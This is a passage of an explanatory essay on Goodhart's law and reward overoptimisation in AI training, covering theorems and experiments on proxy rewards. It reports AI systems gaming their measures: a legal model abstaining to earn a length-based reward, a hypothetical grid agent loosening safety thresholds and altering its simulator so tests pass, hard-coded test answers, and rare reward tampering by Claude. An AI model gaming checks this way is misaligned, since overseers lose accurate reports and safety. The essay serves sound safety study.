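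Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. An output with a reward of 1,000 that appears once in 100 answers adds about 10 to the average reward. An output with a reward of a million that appears once in 100,000 answers adds the same amount but barely changes the model's overall behaviour. By moving to ever rarer and more extreme outputs, a policy can make its average reward arbitrarily high while its KL divergence approaches zero and its usefulness stays the same. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty increases usefulness without limit.

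Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 answers from a chat model, and most of the resulting distributions looked roughly normal. They then used a search method to find sequences with unusually high rewards. Giving the best of these sequences as the answer 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while greatly increasing KL divergence. This is reasonable evidence that the two models did not have heavy tails, though no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It does not show that the models were safe to optimise, because the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not.

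### When errors depend on the goal

An example from a footnote in Kwa and colleagues shows how much independence matters. Imagine a judge who scores very good and very bad candidates perfectly but makes mistakes about mediocre ones. Quality is standard normal. Candidates between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a variance of 4, and everyone else receives none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so the judge looks unbiased. Yet a candidate with a score of 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because true quality of 10 is far rarer. As the threshold rises, the expected goal approaches 1 and goes no further. (The footnote gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre candidates the better ones need less luck to reach a high score, and at extreme thresholds they crowd out the rest.)

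Errors can also be larger for worse candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. As the threshold rises, the expected goal among candidates above it falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another case, in which the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and candidates near the minimum tend to have the largest errors. In the milder version, keeping only candidates with scores above 100 leaves an expected goal of about 0.0001. A lighter error tail makes the expected goal fall even faster, to about 0.000001 at the next whole-number setting for the tail. The usual rule that lighter tails are safer therefore fails when the worst candidates have the largest errors.

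The same authors show that dependence between goal and error need not matter much if the two are jointly normal. The expected goal then changes linearly with the score, so a measure that correlates positively with the goal among ordinary candidates stays useful among extreme ones.

These papers use the word "strong" in different senses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when goal and score are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it when the goal falls to its lowest possible value. In their "benign" case, the correlation disappears among the top scorers but the goal still goes to its maximum. In their "weak" case, the goal stays below some level short of the maximum.

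| Goal and error | Expected goal as the threshold rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal with an upper limit, exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal with an upper limit, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Goal with no lower limit, thickest error tail where the goal is worst | Eventually falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

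Errors that depend on the goal can arise from an ordinary misjudgement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure's only error was to underestimate this shift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommendation systems.

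### A rare output with the highest reward

Some failures of this kind involve no random error, because the same output gets the same mistaken score every time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is again a mixture, here 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
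|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. This hardly matters before training, because nearly all the answers are A or B and the reward ranks those two correctly. Average quality is 0.743, and the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88. Someone who read ten answers would have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing C.

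Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is the reward and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller *λ* means more optimisation pressure.

| *λ* | Share of answer C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
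| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly replaces B with A, and quality improves. Once B is gone, training can raise the reward only by replacing A with C. Between the second row and the last, the reward rises by just 0.03 while quality falls by more than half. Because the reward rises throughout, a developer who saw only the reward would have no reason to stop.

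### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for high proxy scores selects for error as well as for the goal, as when the company hires an applicant who is both able and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that only an exact measure avoids this problem.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches unusual states where the ordinary relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who had learned how wind readings relate to damage on ordinary days would underestimate the damage from a storm. The boat circling in its lagoon is another example.

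*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. A more serious example is suppressing patients' extra heartbeats without preventing deaths.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different aims. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, but people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

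These mechanisms often occur together, and a single feature can be involved in several of them. Gao and colleagues use the length of an answer as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, even at lengths where this stops being true, which is an extremal error. The error is causal if informative answers tend to be both long and good, because padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since averaging several independent measurements reduces random error but won't help if they all reward padding.

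### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for what happens when a powerful optimiser works on an imperfect measure of human values. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the former explanatory website Arbital, builds the idea from two older ones, the first of which is the winner's curse in auctions. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder's estimate is off by a random amount, the winner probably overestimated its value, even though the bidders are right on average.

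The second is the *optimiser's curse* from decision analysis, which applies the same reasoning to anyone who estimates the value of several actions and takes the one that looks best. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The best-looking action will be one of the bad five about 90 per cent of the time. On average, the highest estimate is about $96 among the bad five and about $12 among the good five. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore favours the actions that people understand least.

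"The Optimizer's Curse" also proposes shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation, with more shrinkage for noisier estimates. Here the ten true values have an average of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. With these figures as the prior, the estimate of $96 shrinks to about −$3 and the estimate of $12 hardly changes, so a good action ranks first. But this remedy depends on knowing how noisy each estimate is. Someone who wrongly believed that every estimate had a standard deviation of $2 would shrink the $96 only to about $94 and still choose a bad action.

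Yudkowsky extends this to the definition of the goal itself. Let *V* be what people value and *U* the measure they give an AI system. Even if *U* is right on average, the outcomes with the highest *U* will tend to be those where *U* exceeds *V*. The system needs no ill will for this to happen. A more capable system considers more options, so it is more likely to find small flaws in the definition that a weaker one would miss. Attempted repairs may have the same problem, since a rule telling the system to be cautious where it is uncertain is another definition that may contain flaws.

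Arbital qualifies this argument with Scott Garrabrant's observation that if *U* and *V* are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest *U* is the best way to get a high *V*. Errors in a measure therefore do not by themselves make strong optimisation harmful, and according to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which it is. Later results on tails and dependence supply some of these conditions, but experiments are needed to determine which ones hold for the measures developers use.

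### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements. They needed to judge the quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human raters. Its score, the *gold* reward, counted as the truth in the experiment. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

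They used two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold reward, starting from zero, followed these formulas:

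- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how much the gold reward gains from optimisation at first, and *β* how quickly the gains wear off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks when *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gold reward of 0.83, and the best of 100 gives almost exactly the peak of 1. The best of 1,000 gives 0.95, and the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. At about 24 million answers, the chosen answer would be no better than one picked at random.

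Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. However, they chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it at values up to 60,000. With larger proxy models, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This goes against the expectation that a more capable model will exploit a proxy sooner, but the comparison covers only two model sizes.

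Regressional Goodhart cannot fully explain the decline in gold reward. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would have risen steadily with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails in other reward models, suggest that the proxy's errors depended on quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

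The experiment has two limits. The gold reward is a model's output, so the curves do not show any gap between that model and what people want. The systems were also too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might break down for systems that could deliberately manipulate a reward.

Some training methods learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimise. When another AI model judged the answers, the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

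*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, to find how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. The largest gain is roughly proportional to the square root of *K* or ln *N*, whichever is smaller, where *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *N* is the number of comparisons. Once *K* exceeds ln *N*, the data cannot support further improvement, and more optimisation risks making the results worse.

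More data raises this limit very slowly. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. The theory behind the formula assumes the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, so limited information caps the gain even without heavy tails.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, provide a recent example using questions with clear right answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with the most weight on citations, and ignored whether the answer was right. The researchers separately recorded a true reward, which had no effect on the training: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

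The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy dropped from 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 7.2 per cent. The model had mostly stopped answering rather than switching to wrong answers, and the share of responses with a proper answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words. Even when correct, a bare "yes" would have earned a proxy reward of about −1.1, against an average of about 1.0 in the second half of training.

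Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but their data are also consistent with many responses ending before they reached the answer. The prompt told the model to put its answer at the end, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Late in training, responses averaged 250 tokens. Either way, the reward for length caused the failure, but only the first explanation would mean that the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk have not yet tested the trained model with a higher limit.

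It is also unclear whether the model became worse at law. When it answered, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, up from 55.6 per cent, but it answered only about 35 questions. On a smaller test set, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell to one correct answer out of five. The experiment was a single training run.

The proxy was also much cruder than anything a careful developer would use. The 2022 curves began with a real improvement because those proxies captured something about quality. In this experiment, accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent within the first tenth of training. The experiment therefore shows how completely optimisation can exploit a bad measure, but says little about how a better one would perform.

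Even the measures meant to reveal the problem did badly. The researchers had designed a score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, so after training it was close to its maximum for almost every response, right or wrong. The true reward was not much more help. On the 320 test questions, it works out at about 0.10 before training, when right answers slightly outnumbered wrong ones, and about 0.03 afterwards, when there were hardly any answers to count. This was a small drop, although the share of questions the model answered correctly had fallen from half to one in fourteen.

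## When optimising a proxy must fail: the formal results

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, better proxies slowed the decline in the gold reward but did not prevent it. In several papers, researchers use proofs instead of experiments to study whether any imperfect proxy could be safe to optimise. The proofs depend on assumptions about what counts as failure, how the optimiser behaves and what the world is like, and most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

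### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward, which expresses the goal, with a proxy reward. They call the pair *hackable* if an agent could switch from one available policy to another in a way that raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, so raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward, although the proxy may miss some improvements.

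Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be *equivalent* on the set of policies, meaning that they rank its policies in the same order, as when the proxy is the true reward doubled. Or one of them may be *trivial* on the set, meaning that every policy in it earns the same amount of that reward. The main theorem is that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, no other pairs are unhackable on a set of policies large enough to contain an open set.

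The set of all stochastic policies, which choose between actions with certain probabilities, contains an open set, meaning a region with room to move a little in every direction. When all these policies are available, a proxy for any non-trivial goal is therefore hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score. The paper's abstract mentions only the second exception, the constant reward. Without the first, the result would imply that even a perfect proxy is hackable, which is false by definition.

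Three policies are enough to show why randomness matters. Suppose a cleaning robot makes one choice a day. Its owner wants a clean house, but the proxy is a point that an inspector awards only if the house is spotless.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean thoroughly | 10 | 1 |
| B: clean quickly | 8 | 0 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 5 | 0.5 |

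If the robot can use only A, B or C, the pair is unhackable, because the inspector can't tell a quick clean from no clean but never prefers the worse of two policies. If the robot can also toss a coin, the pair becomes hackable, because switching from B to the coin toss raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 8 to 5.

The general proof starts from the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum. How often the policy takes each action in each state (its *visit counts*, which give less weight to later steps) is multiplied by the reward for doing so, and the results are added up. Each expected reward therefore forms a tilted plane over the space of visit counts. If two planes have different uphill directions, some step goes up one and down the other. An open set always has room for a small step in that direction, but a finite set may have no policy where the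 step would lead.

Ruling out unlikely policies doesn't help much. The theorem still applies to the set of policies that come close to the maximum reward, and to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, because both contain open sets.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, and the original theorem fails. If one policy has a higher true reward than the other, any non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

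The theorem for finite sets proves that a suitable proxy exists but doesn't make one easy to recognise. Suppose a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers can leave out details if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail they keep. To apply this rule, a designer has to know what the proxy omits and how much those omissions matter.

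### Possible failures and likely ones

Even if a harmful switch exists, training may not make it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts complicated behaviour that would serve the goal very well but earns little proxy reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that fails to reward this does no harm in practice.

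The cleaning robot's proxy is another example. It is hackable, but the policy that maximises it, A, is also the best for the owner. Under a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the goal is hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than some reference policy. The robot's proxy cannot be hackable by this definition, because no policy has a higher true reward than A.

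Skalse and colleagues defend their stricter definition by arguing that reinforcement learning often settles on a suboptimal policy, and that nobody can reliably predict which one. A robot that starts with quick cleaning might reach the coin toss and stay there. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every path, but the theorem shows only that this guarantee is unavailable. It doesn't estimate how often training takes a harmful path, which Skalse and colleagues leave to experiments.

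The strict definition also treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses this problem in a related setting, where the reward is correct but the agent plans in an imperfect simulation, called a *world model*. The impossibility result also holds there. On any set of policies that contains an open set, the simulation reverses the true order of some pair of policies unless it ranks them all correctly or they are all equally good in either the simulation or reality.

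The paper then asks how large the reversals can be. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let *δ* be the most by which the simulation can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step. Call a reversal serious if reality and the simulation disagree about two policies and each prefers its favourite by more than *ε*. No serious reversal is possible if the agent's planning horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead still count) is at most

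*H* = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

If *ε* is 1 and the simulation is never wrong by more than one percentage point, *H* is 11 steps. If the simulation is a hundred times more accurate, *H* is 101 steps, only about nine times as long. The formula is for the worst possible task, so an agent may be able to plan much further ahead on an ordinary one.

### When the omitted part matters enough

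Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources assumes that the optimiser actually maximises the proxy, which avoids one weakness of hackability. Everything the proxy omits then falls to its lowest level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts this result and asks when it is bad overall.

Neth thinks the original condition for unlimited damage is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it predicts harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in a real case it may reach its floor first. It is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can obviously do harm under such goals too. Neth proposes two conditions instead:

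- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state that has this attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

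Neth's example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The goal is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If people can measure only happiness and maximise it, they get 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Minimal Balance holds, and the total is 2.39 below the best state's.

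Whether maximising happiness leaves people worse off depends on where they start. If they start with 3 of each attribute, Actual Balance holds and the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they start with 2 of each, Actual Balance fails and the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

Minimal Balance needs only a view about which states are best, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking, so neither requires anyone to put precise numbers on values. Someone who doubts that human values fit any formula will therefore find Neth's argument harder to dismiss.

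Actual Balance is still a factual claim that people have to judge case by case. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so driving something important to its minimum would probably make the world worse. That seems right for a school with a reasonable timetable, but not for one that teaches only music.

The theorem is also limited because it describes where optimisation ends, not how soon outcomes get worse. A proxy could help for years before it does harm. Neth accepts this, quoting Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but replies that it would be foolish to hope we die before seeing any failures. Failures may also come sooner with AI, since developers already train systems with a great deal of optimisation pressure.

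### How much information a proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower limit on how much a designer would have to convey about a goal before a very capable agent could safely pursue it. The paper assumes an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. Designers use such objectives when they want a result they don't know how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer.

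Marklund and colleagues compare an *uninformed policy* with an *uninformed reward*. The policy contains no information about the goal or the environment. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The reward also contains no information about the goal, but the agent pursuing it may still be highly capable. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern, probably with terrible results. A capable optimiser with a bad enough proxy therefore does worse than an agent that knows nothing. The researchers call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two baselines.

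A simplified case shows where the information requirement comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe. An uninformed policy is safe 95 per cent of the time, but only one in 100 of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about is safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the designer must choose the proxy without knowing which one group will turn out to be attainable. For the agent to be safe 90 per cent of the time, the proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome highest in about 90 per cent of the groups. This takes at least 5.5 bits of information about the goal for each group, or 5.5 million bits in total.

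The general formula is

information needed ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the possible environments. *D* is the KL divergence between the required success rate and the success rate under an uninformed reward. In the example, *p* is one in a million and *D* is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99), or about 5.5.

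A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the example would need at least 5.5 million comparisons, 55 times as many as Gao and colleagues collected from their gold model. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more. They consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is everything the agent will ever observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

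That estimate looks too high. The information needed to pick out some safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in 100 is safe, a billion groups would require about 690 megabytes. Human raters could not supply that much through comparisons, but language models learn from far more text than that, though only some of it concerns what people want.

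The energy-grid example is more convincing as an illustration of how such an agent could fail. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to make the code still pass. This risks a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every trick in advance.

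The theorem's weakest assumption is that outcomes have independent rewards, so knowing that one outcome is safe doesn't help predict whether another is. In real goals, the rewards of different outcomes are often related. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the proof to clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that this barely reduces the requirement if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable.

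But the formula depends on the most attainable cluster. If one broad cluster, such as "the grid keeps running much as before", were attainable 90 per cent of the time, the minimum would drop to about six bits. That might not be enough for safety, but the theorem would no longer show that safety was out of reach.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that the objective stays fixed and that random behaviour is much safer than arbitrary optimisation. Their theorem doesn't cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective while the agent works.

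The same paper proves that limiting an agent's capability can make a poor proxy useful. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to this starting point. If some of these policies are better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than this starting point. Weak optimisation only changes how often the agent uses each policy, so even a little information about which are better can help. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The law guarantees that a useful amount of optimisation exists, but the improvement may be tiny, and the proof doesn't show how to find the right amount.

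### An argument for limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use several of these ideas to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training doesn't fully achieve its objective. A network of limited size can't represent every function, the training data differ from the situations the system will meet later, and training stops before it finds the best settings.
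2. The objective doesn't fully express what the developer wants, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and are sometimes inconsistent.
3. Strong optimisation can turn these gaps into serious harm. Whether it does depends on how common very large errors are, but harm is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, since their objectives leave so much open.
4. Nobody can locate the point where harm begins in advance, because that would require the formal description of the goal that developers lack.
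5. Systems that act independently tend to resist correction and acquire resources, since this helps with almost any goal. Failure could therefore lead to a permanent loss of control.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should either stop training early enough to leave a safety margin or restrict the capacity of their models.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but they establish only that the gap is not zero. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Maier and colleagues hedge because the theorems they rely on cover specific families of distributions. With independent, normally distributed errors, for example, more selection keeps helping. The first premise also partly weakens the third, because a system that falls short of its objective has not reached the extreme scores that the theorems describe. Stopping training early, one of the remedies Maier and colleagues recommend,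 leaves this kind of shortfall.

The fourth premise matters less when developers can check the goal as they go. Gao and colleagues could not have known beforehand exactly where their curves would peak, but they could see the peak once they had passed it. Checking doesn't help if nobody can measure the goal or if the harm appears only later. In those cases, the fourth premise also makes the proposed remedy hard to apply, because a developer who can't locate the danger doesn't know how large a safety margin to leave.

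Maier and colleagues answer that a loss of control would be irreversible, so developers cannot safely find the limit by crossing it. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the conclusion then depends on the fifth premise, and they acknowledge that some philosophers dispute that such behaviour is inevitable.

### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its proxy reward. Since 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that care mainly about reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has given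 it no particular reason to press the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward-seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in bins. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that AI systems use exploits, but distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against deliberate tampering, but Turner admits that researchers can't yet reliably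 tell why a model acted as it did, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

Turner has also withdrawn part of the original argument, which assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training. A language model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard training.

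Critics go further. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. One reader of Turner's essay suggests that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model could be dangerous without caring about reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take closely related motives seriously. There is also some direct evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that later training versions of o3 sided more with what they believed their grader wanted.

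Turner's objection does not affect Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because hackability depends on the scores policies receive, not on what an agent wants. It does make Marklund and colleagues' theorem harder to apply to current systems. They acknowledge that a system whose training has ended is not explicitly optimising a reward, and they leave open when such systems are safe.

Turner agrees with Maier and colleagues that training doesn't reliably produce a system that maximises the objective it was trained on, but they draw opposite lessons. Turner concludes that developers should worry less about whether an objective is safe to maximise and more about which behaviour training strengthens. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't reliably give a system any goal, including a safe one.

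An agent can exploit a reward without wanting it. In CoastRunners, training strengthened the boat's circling simply because circling scored well. If the agent had never come across the lagoon where the boat circled, training could not have strengthened that behaviour, however hackable the score was.

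## Why solutions to hard problems are difficult to foresee

The second premise is that people usually can't foresee every exploit when a problem is hard or new. For example, OpenAI's researchers could have removed the rewards from the lagoon in CoastRunners, but they would first have had to foresee the exploit there. Several reasons support this premise, some much more strongly than others.

### Tasks defined by their results

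People who know how to do something can describe the method and check that someone follows it, as a teacher does when marking each line of a long division. When nobody knows a method, as with a cure for cancer, people can describe only the result they want. That description allows every method that produces the result, including methods the designer could not forbid because nobody had thought of them.

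Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a failure in which a designer chooses a measure expecting good options to score highest, but an option the designer never imagined scores higher and is not good. In the article's example, someone tells an AI system to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The system could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces.

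*Unforeseen maximum* also describes a real proposal that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made at a conference in 2009. He suggested that an AI system's goal should be to keep improving how well it can compress the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate science and art, since both involve finding patterns. In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the system could instead build devices that produce scrambled data and later reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and would then compress to almost nothing, a huge gain that would teach nobody anything about the universe. Science and art were both good ways to improve compression, but Schmidhuber had left out one that scored higher.

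Both examples are thought experiments, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases that researchers saw happen. In digital evolution, a program makes many copies of a design with small random changes, scores each copy and uses the best ones to produce the next generation. In one case, physicists wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied their standard formula for the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the formula, the next result broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

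An evolved lens system beat the best earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A program that repairs faulty software made a sorting routine always return an empty list, which passed the tests because they checked only that the output was in order. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts leave much of what they know out of a measure, because it doesn't occur to them to exclude solutions they find ridiculous. For example, nobody specifies that a camera lens must be less than a few metres thick, because any human designer would already know that.

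Blocking one exploit may not help anyone foresee the next. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then instead measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures grew into a long pole with a heavy head. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

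Specifying only the result can also work well. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could never invent even a table, partly because nobody could write a suitable score for one. Bentley wrote a score that rewarded a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The algorithm produced several working tables, including one with a small, heavy base, and people used one of them for nearly two decades. The score did not specify legs, so the algorithm could find designs without the usual four.

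Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories as the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often digital evolution produces surprises of either kind. But the results surprised specialists, even in problems as ordinary as sorting a list. Lehman and colleagues also warn that such results look obvious afterwards, which makes it easy to underestimate how hard they were to predict.

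### More candidates than anyone can inspect

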